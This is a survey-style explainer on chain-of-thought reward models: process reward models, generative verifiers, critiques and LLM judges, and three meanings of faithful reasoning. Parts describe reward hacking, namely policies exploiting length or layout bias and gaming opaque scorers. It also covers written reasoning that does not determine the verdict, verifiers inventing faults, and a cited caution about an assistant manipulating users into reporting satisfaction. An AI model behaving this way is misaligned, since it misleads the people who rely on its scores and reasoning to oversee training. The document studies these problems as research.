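# Chain-of-Thought Reward Models: Four Strategies for Making Their Reasoning Faithful

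## What a reward model does, and three meanings of faithful reasoning

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores the outputs of another model, called the policy. The policy is usually a large language model, which produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The reward model takes in a question and the policy's response and returns a judgment, most often a single number. Developers use that number to pick the best of several responses, or to train the policy to produce more responses like the high-scoring ones. The reward model stands in for human judgment because nobody has a formula for a helpful answer, and people cannot read every response that a training run generates.

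Since 2022, reward models have increasingly written out their reasoning before giving a score. Researchers hope that when the reasoning is good, the score will be based on it. They often call this "faithful" reasoning, but they use the term in at least three senses, and a reward model's reasoning can be faithful in one sense without being faithful in the others.

### From preference pairs to a score

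Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the method in three steps. Developers start with a language model that can follow instructions. They then collect preference data, in which people mark the better of two responses to the same prompt, and fit a reward model to these pairs. Finally, they optimise the language model with reinforcement learning. It generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

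A preference pair records which response won but not by how much, so training needs a rule that links comparisons to numbers. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which, according to Sun (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, began as a model for matching players in games. Each response has a strength, exp(r), where r is its score, and its chance of winning is its share of the combined strength:

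P(a preferred to b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b))

The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), turns any number z into a probability. Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a lead of two points gives 88 per cent. Training minimises −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over the pairs. For a single pair, this loss is 0.13 if the chosen response is two points ahead and 2.13 if it is two points behind, so the model learns to score chosen responses above rejected ones. Only the difference between scores affects the loss, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing, and a score of 7 is meaningful only in comparison with another score. Sun argues that even the Bradley-Terry form is unnecessary, because a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly.

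Lambert describes the standard reward model as a language model with a small extra layer that converts the internal state at the last token into one number. Where a task has a checkable answer, developers can train the reward model on right-or-wrong labels instead of preferences. An outcome reward model predicts whether a solution ends in the correct answer, while a process reward model scores each step.

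### What happens to the score

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N, in which the policy produces N responses to one prompt and the system keeps the one the reward model scores highest. This leaves the policy unchanged and requires only extra computation. It also selects for the reward model's mistakes, since the top response may be one that the reward model overrates.

Reinforcement learning alters the policy itself. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the objective in compact form. Training looks for the policy π that maximises

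average reward of π's responses − τ · KL(π, π_ref)

where π_ref is the policy before training, KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another), and τ sets the price of moving. The best possible policy has a closed form: it gives each response y a probability proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/τ). In other words, a reward gap between two responses multiplies the odds of one over the other by the exponential of the gap divided by τ.

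This exponential explains why small errors in a reward model matter. The training loss doesn't depend on why a response won, so a reward model can lower it by favouring any surface feature that correlates with winning. Suppose that the longer response wins 60 per cent of the pairs in a data set, and that a reward model learns only length. The loss is lowest when the longer response scores ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 points, higher. With τ at 0.1, the optimal policy then multiplies the odds of the long response over the short one by 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58, which turns the annotators' mild preference into almost a rule. These figures are invented, but Lambert lists length bias among the known difficulties of the method, and the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) connects it to annotators who preferred longer answers.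 Headings, bold type and emojis can affect the score in the same way.

A developer who sees only the scores has little chance of noticing, because a lead of 0.4 looks the same whether it comes from a correct multiplication or a tidy layout. Pan and colleagues object to the "single opaque scalar output" of such models for this reason. The developer can edit a response and score it again, but that only uncovers features they already suspect.

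Generative reward models are the main alternative. They give their evaluation as text, or as the probability of a generated token. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the model writes a critique of two candidate responses and then names the better one. Readers can examine the critique as well as the score, but the critique may not be reliable evidence about the score.

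### Two chains of thought

A chain of thought is a sequence of reasoning steps, written as text, that leads to a conclusion. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) splits a policy's output into two parts, y = (c, a), where c is the chain and a is the answer. A reward model that reasons also writes a chain. It reads the question, c and a, then writes its reasons v and its verdict w, which may be a score, a yes or no, or a choice between candidates. The solution trace c is the policy's reasoning about the problem, and the rationale v is the reward model's reasoning about the policy's work.

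Both appear in the training data of *Generative Verifiers* (2024). Each example's input is a problem and a proposed solution, and its target is a rationale that checks the solution, followed by the single token "Yes" or "No".

Much of the literature calls both "faithfulness" without distinguishing them. *C2-Faith* (2026), a benchmark for judges (language models that evaluate outputs, with or without special training), defines faithfulness as whether a reasoning trace genuinely supports its answer. Faithfulness here is a property of the solution trace that the judge must detect. Pan and colleagues also apply the term to the trace, defining it as the match between the written steps and the computation that produced the answer. Their "faithfulness bias" is a reward model's tendency to favour explanations that sound plausible over faithful ones.

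A reward model's ability to spot bad traces is separate from how accurately it reports its own reasons. A model that outputs only a number might be excellent at spotting bad traces, and one that reports its reasons completely accurately might still be a poor judge. So when a paper claims that a reward model improves faithfulness, the claim could be about the reward model's own chain of thought or the one it is judging.

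### Three properties of a rationale

Causal faithfulness is the degree to which the written rationale reflects what determined the verdict. The idea comes from research on explaining neural networks. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) use "faithfulness" for how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process and "plausibility" for how convincing it is to people, and warn that confusing the two is dangerous. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) apply the idea to judges, calling an explanation faithful if it reflects the text features that determine the judge's ranking.

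They also propose a formula, which is less convincing. It requires that, once the evidence is fixed, the explanation make no difference to the distribution of verdicts. That may suit a judge that decides first and explains afterwards, but a reward model that reasons before scoring is supposed to base its score on its rationale. Such a model would fail the condition exactly when its rationale affected the verdict, and would pass if its explanation were empty. Their practical substitute, which is better, is to change something that should not matter, such as a label attached to one of the texts, and see whether the ranking and the explanation change. This evidence is still indirect, because nobody can observe the decision process itself. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem, because different proxies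 rest on different assumptions.

Soundness of reasons means that the rationale names the considerations that justify the verdict. It depends on the case and the reasons given, not on what happened inside the model. The usual test compares the rationale with reference reasons. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) breaks an expert's explanation into separate points and measures what share of them the model's rationale recovers. The weakness of such a test is that a rationale gets no credit for citing a good consideration that the expert overlooked.

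A correct verdict is weak evidence of sound reasoning, because a guess between two responses is right half the time. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) contrasts this with mathematics, where so many answers are possible that invalid reasoning seldom reaches the correct one. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), which tests whether models can check proofs, calls a correct verdict on a proof a "coincidentally correct judgment" when the rationale for the verdict is wrong or incomplete. In outcome-only training, a reward model learns only from whether its verdict matches the label. Li and colleagues point out that a bad critique followed by the right choice therefore earns the same reward as a good one.

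Grounding is the weaker requirement that the factual claims in the rationale be true of the outputs being judged. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, ran into the problem of ungrounded claims when they trained a verifier to list the faults in a mathematical proof and then score it 0, 0.5 or 1. If the reward depends only on the score, a verifier can get full reward on a flawed proof while listing faults that the proof does not contain. Quoting the output, running code or searching for the cited fact can expose such false claims.

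### One right verdict, four rationales

Take an invented question. Pens cost £3 each, and an order over £30 gets £5 off. What do 12 pens cost?

- Answer A has "12 × 3 = 36" on one line, "36 − 5 = 31" on the next, and then the result, **£31**, in bold.
- Answer B is a single line: "12 × 3 = 38, minus 5 is 33, so £33."

Answer B contains an arithmetic error, and the correct verdict is that Answer A is better. The reward model reaches this verdict in every case below.

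A rationale with all three properties might read: "B gives 12 × 3 as 38. The product is 36, so B's total is £2 too high, and A's is correct." It is causally faithful only if the wrong product lowered B's score.

Grounding fails if the rationale reads, "B gives 12 × 3 as 38 instead of 36, and it also forgets the discount." The rationale includes the decisive fault, the arithmetic error, and we can suppose that this error did decide the verdict. But B does subtract the £5 discount, so the second claim is false, and anyone who reads B can catch it.

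This rationale fails on soundness: "A puts each step on its own line and its result in bold, while B crowds everything together." It accurately describes the two answers, and it may be causally faithful if the layout determined the score. But layout does not make £31 the right price, and the same reward model could well choose a wrong answer that was better presented.

Causal faithfulness fails if the model writes the same good rationale as before but the layout determines its verdict. The rationale is now true and gives the right reason, but it has nothing to do with the score. Reading it can't reveal this, so one has to intervene, for example by correcting B's arithmetic and leaving its layout alone. If the arithmetic slip had determined the verdict, A's lead should shrink or vanish, but here it stays the same. Swapping the two layouts would make B the winner, even with the slip uncorrected.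 Researchers have run similar intervention tests since 2023.

The last case matters most for training, because the policy usually receives only the verdict. A policy trained on this reward model would learn to use line breaks and bold type, no matter how good the arithmetic in the rationales was.

All four rationales seem plausible on a quick read. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that the way language models learn favours explanations that sound right over ones that reflect the model's reasoning. Generative reward models are language models too, so the argument also applies to them. Asking people whether a rationale is convincing therefore tests none of the three properties unless they also check it against the answers, and even that doesn't test causal faithfulness.

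### The same words for different properties

Researchers have not agreed on names for these meanings. Tapwal and colleagues use "faithful" in the causal sense, whereas Shao and colleagues use "faithfulness" to mean grounding when they describe a verifier's fault-finding. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (2025) applies the word to the policy's answer, calling a sentence faithful if it agrees with the source text or reasonably follows from it. The paper treats correctness separately because the source may be wrong or out of date.

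"Consistent" is also used in different senses. The "rationale consistency" of Wang and colleagues is agreement with human reasons, so it measures soundness. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026), which studies models that answer questions about images, counts an output as consistent if the final letter matches the answer reached in the written reasoning. A mismatch is good evidence that the written reasoning did not determine the answer, but a match is much weaker evidence that it did. The "Fidelity Score" of *R-Align* (2026) requires both a correct decision and a correct rationale, so it combines accuracy with soundness and does not test whether the rationale caused the decision. Two papers can therefore report unrelated gains in "faithfulness".

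### Four strategies

Researchers have pursued four main strategies for getting better-founded scores, with overlapping histories, and each is directed mainly at one of the three properties.

Process reward models grade intermediate steps to encourage soundness. The reward depends on whether each step of the solution trace is valid, so a correct final answer reached by luck is not enough.

*Generative Verifiers* treats reward as next-token prediction. The model writes its rationale first, then computes the probability of "Yes" with that rationale in its input. This is meant to make the verdict causally depend on the rationale.

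Ranking chains of thought also aims at soundness, but it trains a model to compare chains and place better ones above worse ones. *Learning to Rank Chain-of-Thought* (2025) does this for candidate solution traces.

Checking claims with external tools, rather than relying on the language model's own judgment, aims at grounding. These tools include the search engines, calculators and program execution that *Igniting Language Intelligence* (2023) surveys, and the compilers, unit tests and proof checkers that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classes as symbolic verifiers.

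## Grading the intermediate steps of a solution, 2021 to 2026

Researchers developed process reward models because outcome reward models also learn to reward wrong reasoning that happens to end in the right answer.

### Verifiers trained on final answers

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, trained an outcome reward model, which they called a verifier. They also built the data set for it, GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 school word problems that take two to eight steps of simple arithmetic. A language model wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and each solution counted as correct if its final answer was right. The verifier learned to predict that label. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and r is the verifier's estimate of the probability that the solution is correct, the loss for one solution is

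−[y · log r + (1 − y) · log(1 − r)]

At test time the verifier picked the best of 100 new solutions, which raised accuracy about as much as making the language model 30 times larger.

Cobbe and colleagues acknowledged that solutions with flawed reasoning but right answers entered the verifier's training data as good examples. A small verifier could also pick well among the solutions of a much larger model, which they took as a hint that it relied on coarse heuristics rather than checking solutions closely. Accuracy rose with the number of candidate solutions up to 400 and then began to fall, probably because a larger pool contains more wrong solutions that fool the verifier.

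### Human labels for each step

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, measured how often right answers come from wrong steps. Human readers checked GSM8K solutions with correct final answers, and the share containing at least one wrong step was called the trace error rate. The rate was 19.8 per cent for a model trained by reinforcement learning on final answers alone. Asked how many face masks a man uses in two days if he uses 6 a day, the model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied 6 by 2 and gave the right answer, 12. A model trained to imitate human-written solutions had a trace error rate of only 11.4 per cent, although it got about as many final answers wrong (22.3 per cent, against 23.5 for the reinforcement-learning model).

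They then trained a process reward model. Annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake, meaning a false statement or a move that a solver would have to undo to reach the right answer. Steps before it counted as correct, and that step and all later ones counted as incorrect. This gave 9,856 labels on 1,560 solutions. The training loss is the loss above, computed for each step with that step's label and summed over the steps.

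The step labels made little difference when Uesato and colleagues used each reward model to choose among 96 solutions from the imitation-trained model. With the outcome reward model, 14.8 per cent of final answers were wrong and the trace error was 4.4 per cent. With the process reward model, 14.1 per cent of final answers were wrong and the trace error was 3.5 per cent. The gap in trace error is well within the noise. Depending on whether both annotators or only one had to see a mistake, the trace error ranged from 0.6 to 8.3 per cent for the outcome reward model and from 0.5 to 6.5 per cent for the process reward model.

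One reason may be that the outcome reward model had learned to check steps even though it was trained on final answers. Its step-by-step predictions agreed with human step labels 85 per cent of the time, but with the final-answer labels only 77 per cent. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a valid step is easier for a model than working out the answer internally. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers. In other fields, bad behaviour can help produce a good result, as when an assistant manipulates users into reporting that they are satisfied.

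Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, found a clear advantage for step labels, using far more of them and the harder problems of the MATH data set. Their annotators labelled each step positive, negative or neutral and, for most of the data, stopped at the first negative one. After filtering, the released data set, PRM800K, had about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The team mostly chose solutions that the current process reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, because the model must have missed at least one mistake in them. In a smaller simulation, choosing solutions at random took about 2.6 times as many labels to get the same performance.

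The resulting process reward model chose one of 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and 78.2 per cent of its choices had the right answer. The outcome reward model did only slightly better than a majority vote among the solutions, and it fell further behind the process reward model as the number of candidates grew. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the process reward model got 72.9 per cent right, compared with 63.8 per cent for the outcome reward model and 61.3 per cent for majority voting.

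The two reward models had trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a controlled comparison. They used the large process reward model in place of human annotators and trained small reward models on identical solutions, varying only the labels. Step labels worked best. Among models trained with one label per solution, those with labels from the large reward model did better than those with labels from checking the final answer, because solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning pass a final-answer check. Step labels therefore helped both by keeping such solutions from counting as good examples and by showing where a bad solution went wrong. Lightman and colleagues think the earlier null result reflects the small number of step labels. Their own curves fit that explanation, since a little process supervision performs about as well as a lot of outcome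 supervision.

However, the 78.2 per cent counts correct final answers, not solutions that were sound throughout. The paper includes some mistakes that the process reward model missed. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The solution counted five ways out of 30 for the two bags to end up with the same contents. It overlooked that Bob would have two balls of the colour he received and could return either, so there are ten ways.

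These benchmarks are much easier for newer models. Uesato and colleagues' best system got 12.7 per cent of GSM8K answers wrong. A year later, *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) reduced that to 6.7 per cent with an openly available model. Up to 2 per cent of the problems in GSM8K may themselves be faulty. Lightman and colleagues moved 4,500 of MATH's test problems into their training data, and the remaining 500 became a separate benchmark, MATH500. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) classes GSM8K and MATH500 as the easier of six test sets and raises the possibility that models have seen such problems in training. The early results are still useful for comparing methods on the same problems, but they are a poor guide to how well current reward models work.

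### Step labels from sampled continuations

PRM800K took about a million human judgments, and few groups could afford to repeat the exercise. *Math-Shepherd* replaced the annotators with sampling, known as Monte Carlo estimation. To label a step, a language model called the completer continues the solution from that step N times, and a program checks the final answers. There are two ways to turn the results into a label:

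- soft label = the share of the N continuations that reach the right answer
- hard label = 1 if at least one continuation reaches the right answer, and 0 if none does

With N set to 8, Wang, Li and colleagues labelled about 440,000 solutions without human step labels. Using the resulting reward model to choose among 256 solutions from a 70-billion-parameter model gave 44.5 per cent accuracy on MATH500, compared with 40.4 for an outcome reward model and 39.4 for majority voting. When a stronger model wrote the solutions, the advantage over the outcome reward model shrank from 4.1 points to 1.7.

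Both labels measure how likely the completer is to succeed from a given point, not whether the step is valid. In the invented pens question, 12 pens cost £3 each, orders over £30 get £5 off, and the total is £31. Suppose a solution begins "12 × 3 = 38", and three of eight continuations correct this to 36 and reach £31, while the other five carry the error through to £33. The soft label is 3/8, or 0.375. The hard label is 1, the same as for a solution that begins "12 × 3 = 36", although a human annotator would have marked the step wrong.

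This can happen even when recovery is rare. If each of eight continuations has a 10 per cent chance of recovering from a wrong step, at least one recovers 57 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9⁸), and the step gets a good label. The opposite error occurs on hard problems. If the completer has only a 10 per cent chance of succeeding from a valid step, that step gets a bad label 43 per cent of the time. A stronger completer should mislabel fewer valid steps but more wrong ones, because it recovers from more wrong steps.

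Wang, Li and colleagues accept that their labels are noisy but point out that training on them works. They used the hard labels because these fit ordinary language-model training without modification. The soft labels would keep more information, but they are also imprecise. If the true success rate is one half, an estimate from eight continuations has a standard error of about 18 percentage points. Du and colleagues criticise the small sample and the use of a completer other than the model that wrote the solution, since one may succeed from a point where the other fails.

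*LeanPRM* (2026) still lists human annotators and sampled continuations as the main sources of step labels. It proposes Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, as a third source.

### Combining the step scores

A process reward model scores each step, but choosing between solutions requires one score per solution. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores, treating the product as the probability that every step is correct. Wang, Li and colleagues used the lowest step score.

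Suppose one solution has step scores of 0.95, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9. Their product is 0.231 and their minimum is 0.3. A second solution has ten steps, each scored 0.9, so its product is 0.349 and its minimum is 0.9. Both rules rank the second solution higher, but the product rule does so only narrowly, even though every step scored well. If the second solution had fourteen such steps, its product would fall to 0.229, and the product rule would rank it below the solution with the weak step.

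Multiplying the step scores penalises long solutions, while taking the minimum ignores accumulated risk. Under the minimum, a hundred steps with a 10 per cent chance of error each get the same score as one such step. The choice mattered little on MATH. Lightman and colleagues got 78.2 per cent with the product and 77.6 with the minimum when they counted neutral steps as good, and 77.4 and 77.8 when they counted them as bad. The rules might differ more on the traces of hundreds of steps that reasoning models now produce. Neither rule considers whether the answer depends on the weak step, so a slip in a digression that the solution later abandons lowers the score as much as one in the main argument.

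### Writing out a check of each step

The process reward models described so far output numbers without reasons. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) objects that such a model is still a learned judge, with opaque scoring that a policy can learn to game. It replaces the learned scores with programmed checks. Another response is to have the reward model write out its reasons. According to *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025), these generative process reward models write a critique of each step before scoring it, and base the score on the critique and the steps so far.

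*Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) introduced ThinkPRM, which checks every step of a solution in writing. Its developers fine-tuned language models that already wrote long chains of thought, using only 8,000 step labels, about 1 per cent of those in PRM800K. The 14-billion-parameter version did better on ProcessBench, a test of finding mistakes in solutions, than process reward models that output only scores and were trained on roughly 100 times more data. ThinkPRM also did better at choosing solutions on MATH500 and on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition.

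This is probably because a model that can already reason about mathematics needs few examples to learn to apply that ability to someone else's work. ThinkPRM needs more computation than the process reward model of Lightman and colleagues, which scored a whole solution in a single pass, because it has to generate a long text first.

ProcessBench and best-of-N selection test ThinkPRM's verdicts but not its written checks. A reward model can reach a right verdict through bad reasoning, which is the same problem that process supervision was meant to solve in the solutions being graded.

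### Right answers with flawed derivations

In *PRIME*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) test directly whether verifiers notice wrong reasoning behind a right answer. They had a range of language models solve mathematics, science and engineering problems from university textbooks and exams. To find solutions that are hard to judge, they had GPT-OSS-120B check each one eight times and kept only those on which its verdicts varied. Eighteen experts then labelled about 2,530 solutions for whether the final answer was right and whether the solution as a whole was right, with sound reasoning that leads to the answer. They report that 16.98 per cent of the responses they annotated had a right answer and a flawed derivation. Because the benchmark keeps only hard cases, this figure doesn't measure how common such responses are in general.

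The table shows the percentage of judgments on which a verifier agreed with the experts, averaged over the benchmark. "Thinking" means the model wrote a long chain of thought before its verdict.

| Verifier | Final answer | Whole solution |
|---|---|---|
| CompassVerifier-32B | 88.7 | 73.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 87.8 | 77.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 91.4 | 87.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.6 | 78.9 |
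| Claude Opus 4.5, thinking | 88.2 | 82.3 |
| GPT-5, thinking | 90.2 | 88.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking | 91.5 | 88.6 |

CompassVerifier, a model trained to compare final answers, does this about as well as the general models, but it loses 15 points when it also has to judge the derivation. Reasoning first reduces DeepSeek-V3.2's loss from almost 11 points to about 4. This is good evidence for the idea behind ThinkPRM, because the model is the same in both cases. All the models in the table date from 2025, and stronger ones have appeared since.

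PRIME compares only the verdicts, so a verifier also gets full credit when it rejects a flawed solution for the wrong reason. Still, accuracy on PRIME seems to matter for training. Wang, Guo and colleagues found that it closely predicted how much a policy improved when the verifier supplied the reward. They also found that rewarding sound derivations raised competition scores by 7 to 9 points compared with rewarding correct answers alone.

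### Valid steps and steps that mattered

Lightman and colleagues argued that process supervision is safer than outcome supervision because it "directly rewards an aligned chain-of-thought". This is plausible if the model reaches its answer through its chain of thought. Uesato and colleagues had already cautioned that it may not, since most of the reasoning may take place in the network's internal activations. A policy could then write valid steps, earn full reward for each, and reach its answer another way.

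Du and colleagues tested whether a reader can tell from the text which steps mattered. They define the importance of a step as its advantage, a term from reinforcement learning:

advantage = P(same final answer, continuing from after the step) − P(same final answer, continuing from before it)

"Same" means the answer the model originally gave, right or wrong. They estimated each probability from 50 continuations by the model that wrote the trace, and called a step consequential if it very likely changed the probability by more than 10 percentage points. If we count correct answers instead, the advantage is the difference between two successive *Math-Shepherd*-style soft labels.

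In one solution to a geometry problem, two almost identically worded steps raise the possibility of a mistake. Only one had any effect. It led the model to find a sign error in the coordinates of a point and raised the probability of its final answer from about 52 to 94 per cent.

Consequential steps are rare, making up only 1.8 per cent of the steps in traces from Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, with its thinking mode off. Du and colleagues asked language models to find these steps from the text and scored the results by the area under the precision-recall curve. Guessing scores about 0.02, and even an ideal judge would score only about 0.6 because the importance estimates are noisy. The best model that worked from a prompt alone scored about a ninth of the ideal judge's score. Models trained for the task reached 0.28 to 0.30 on responses with a wrong final answer but only 0.065 to 0.10 on responses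 with a right one, and larger models did little better than small ones. Results were even worse when importance was defined as progress towards the correct answer, which is the quantity closest to what a reward model learns from sampled continuations.

Step scores can correctly mark every step as valid and still give almost no information about which steps affected the answer. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses the scores to work out how the answer was produced.

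A step with no advantage may still have been used, though. Du and colleagues give the example of a model working out a logical expression that it can solve reliably. The step that evaluates one part of the expression is necessary, but its advantage is zero, because a model that starts again from just before that step will write an equivalent one. The same caution applies to their inference that the model has in effect solved some problems before it starts to write. They base this on the 61 per cent of responses in thinking mode, and 24 per cent without it, in which the right answer was the likely outcome from the first step. But the sampled continuations contain reasoning too, so the model may be reliable because it can count on writing that reasoning. To find out whether it relied on a particular step, one has to alter the step and see whether the answer changes.

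Another of their experiments comes closer to showing reasoning that does not affect the answer. They gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 stories about everyday moral conflicts and asked whether the narrator was in the wrong. Without a hint, 58 per cent of the responses contained at least one consequential step. When the prompt included a hint about the answer, the model followed it 95 per cent of the time, and the share of responses with a consequential step fell to 15 per cent. The model still wrote out its reasoning, but in most cases the answer was nearly certain before the reasoning began.

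The opposite case, a correct answer with an invalid trace, is easier to study where a program can check every step. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) used iGSM, a synthetic relative of GSM8K that records which quantities each step should use. They trained small models from scratch on only valid traces of up to 15 operations, then tested them on longer problems. The share of correct answers that came with an invalid trace rose from 0.5 per cent at 15 operations to 7.5 per cent at 20 and 31.6 per cent at 23.

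About half of the invalid traces at 23 operations had no visible fault in their form or arithmetic. Nearly all of these used the wrong quantity, for example by adding the number of manatees in a marsh instead of the number of salivary glands in a manatee, when both happened to be 21. The sum is right, so a grader can catch the mistake only by comparing the step with the problem. Such coincidences are more common in iGSM than in ordinary arithmetic because all its numbers lie between 0 and 22. Puduppully and colleagues say that their results do not carry over directly to large models and that they did not measure causal faithfulness.

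They did find that an invalid trace can be useful. In one experiment they scrambled the first 30 per cent of the sentences in every training trace. The trained model then produced traces that began with jumbled words and continued with readable steps. None of these traces passed the checker, and an ideal step grader would have rejected them all. The model still solved 75 per cent of problems with 15 operations, compared with 25 per cent for a model trained to answer without a trace.

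## Writing a critique before the score, 2022 to 2024

The predecessors of ThinkPRM's written checks date from 2022, when researchers began using language models to write criticism of whole answers, first to help human readers and later to produce preference labels. By 2024, reward models were writing the criticism themselves.

### Detecting a flaw and putting it into words

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to criticise their own answers. The main task was to summarise one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story. A single model learned from human examples to write the summary, say "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a summary had flaws, and write a critique naming a flaw.

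Labellers found about 50 per cent more faults when they could see the model's critiques. When another labeller had deliberately planted a flaw in a summary, they found it 45 per cent of the time with the critiques and 27 per cent without.

Saunders and colleagues then compared what the model could detect with what it could put into a critique. They used each ability to choose the better of two answers that the model had written to the same question. For detection, they took the answer with the lower probability of "Yes, this has flaws". For critiquing, the model criticised both answers, a person judged how valid and severe each critique was, and the answer with the milder critique won. The difference is the detection-critique gap:

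gap = quality of answers chosen by detection − quality of answers chosen by critique

In an invented example, half of a model's answers are right. A perfect method of choosing between two answers would pick a right one 75 per cent of the time, because both are wrong in a quarter of pairs. If choosing by detection achieves 70 per cent and choosing by critiques achieves 60, the gap is 10 points, because the model detects some wrong answers without producing critiques that explain what is wrong with them.

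The gap was positive for summaries and for 3-SAT, a logic puzzle that involves finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions. It was negative for six-digit addition and for a reading-comprehension test. As models grew, the gap on summaries stayed about the same. The positive results are more informative because the method favors critiques. A person discards the invalid ones, so the model can suggest faults it is unsure of without penalty.

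A positive gap is a problem for faithfulness because a reward model's score can draw on anything the model detects, including things its critique leaves out. The omitted reason may also be a bad one. Saunders and colleagues suggest that their model might recognise a labeller's writing style and guess that this labeller's summaries tend to have flaws, which a critique would be unlikely to mention. They also concede that critiques can't help when a model can't put the problem into words.

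### Preference labels from a chain of thought

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), from Anthropic, replaced human labels for harmlessness with a language model's judgments. This model, called the feedback model, reads a conversation, two possible responses and a written principle, such as that the less harmful response is better. It then answers "(A)" or "(B)", and the probabilities of the two letters become the label for training an ordinary reward model. These labels were fairly well calibrated, meaning that the feedback model was right about as often as its probabilities implied.

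Bai and colleagues also tried having the feedback model reason step by step before answering. On 438 test comparisons, this made the larger models considerably more accurate. But the reasoning usually ended by stating which response was better, so the model assigned a probability close to 1 to that response's letter.

The overconfidence comes from looking at only one rationale. If v is a rationale, the feedback model's overall probability of choosing A is

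P(A) = sum over all v of P(v) · P(A given v)

If 65 per cent of the rationales a model might write favour A, and each one makes the choice almost certain, the overall probability of choosing A is about 65 per cent. But a label from a single rationale will be close to either 1 or 0, because the uncertainty is about which rationale the model will write, and writing one removes it.

Averaging over several rationales restores some of it, and averaging five gave a small further gain on the test comparisons. For the training labels, Bai and colleagues instead clamped the probabilities, which takes less compute. Anything above 60 per cent became 60, and anything below 40 became 40. A looser clamp at 20 and 80 per cent helped less. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a label of 0.99 corresponds to a score gap of 4.6 points, while 0.6 corresponds to only 0.4. Without the clamp, the trained assistant learned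 to give more extreme responses.

The drawback of this fix is that almost every label now has the same strength, so a comparison on which the feedback model would give the same answer every time counts no more than a near toss-up. Reasoning also had only a small effect on the final assistant, which was slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful than one trained on labels made without reasoning.

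The reward model in this method never receives the rationales. It learns from the labels and outputs a number, so the reasoning affects the reward only through the labels.

Results from another stage of the method cast doubt on how much the written criticism mattered. In this stage, the assistant criticises its own harmful response and then rewrites it. Bai and colleagues found that the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet the rewritten responses were generally less harmful. For large models, skipping the critique made no noticeable difference. They kept the critiques partly because these might make the model's reasoning more transparent. That argument is weak if the critique is often wrong and the rewrite is about as good without it.

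### Judges misled by the answers they grade

A year later, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, studied general chat models used as judges without special training. They gave the judge a question and two answers and asked which was better. GPT-4's verdicts agreed with human preferences more than 80 per cent of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. Zheng and colleagues counted the judges' written explanations as an advantage because the explanations made the verdicts interpretable.

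One of Zheng and colleagues' own examples shows why that is risky. GPT-4 preferred an answer from GPT-3.5 to one from Vicuna-13B, explaining that it was more detailed. When they swapped the order of the two answers, GPT-4 preferred Vicuna's. The amount of detail had not changed, so the explanation left out something that affected the verdict.

Mathematics exposed another weakness. GPT-4 misjudged answers to elementary problems that it could solve when asked separately, because the wrong solutions in front of it led it astray. Zheng and colleagues measured this on ten mathematics questions, showing each pair of answers in both orders. They counted a failure whenever GPT-4 called an incorrect answer correct:

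- with the default prompt, it failed in 14 of 20 cases
- with a chain-of-thought prompt, it failed in 6 of 20
- with a reference solution to compare against, it failed in 3 of 20

Ten questions is a small sample, but the differences are large. Reasoning helped, and a solution produced separately from the judge's reasoning helped more, probably because the wrong answers could not influence it. Later judges combined the two methods. *JudgeBench* (2024), a benchmark for judges, includes one that is prompted to write its own reference answer before analysing the two responses.

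### A critique inside the reward model

Prompted judges could produce explanations, but in 2024 they generally did worse than trained reward models at picking the preferred response. One way to combine the two is to give a trained reward model critiques as input. *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024) did this with critiques from other language models, and the results depended heavily on which model wrote them. For a reward model built on LLaMA-7B, critiques from GPT-4 Turbo improved all five reported scores, while critiques from the much weaker LLaMA2-7B-Chat lowered three of the five. The approach also requires running a second model every time the reward model scores a response.

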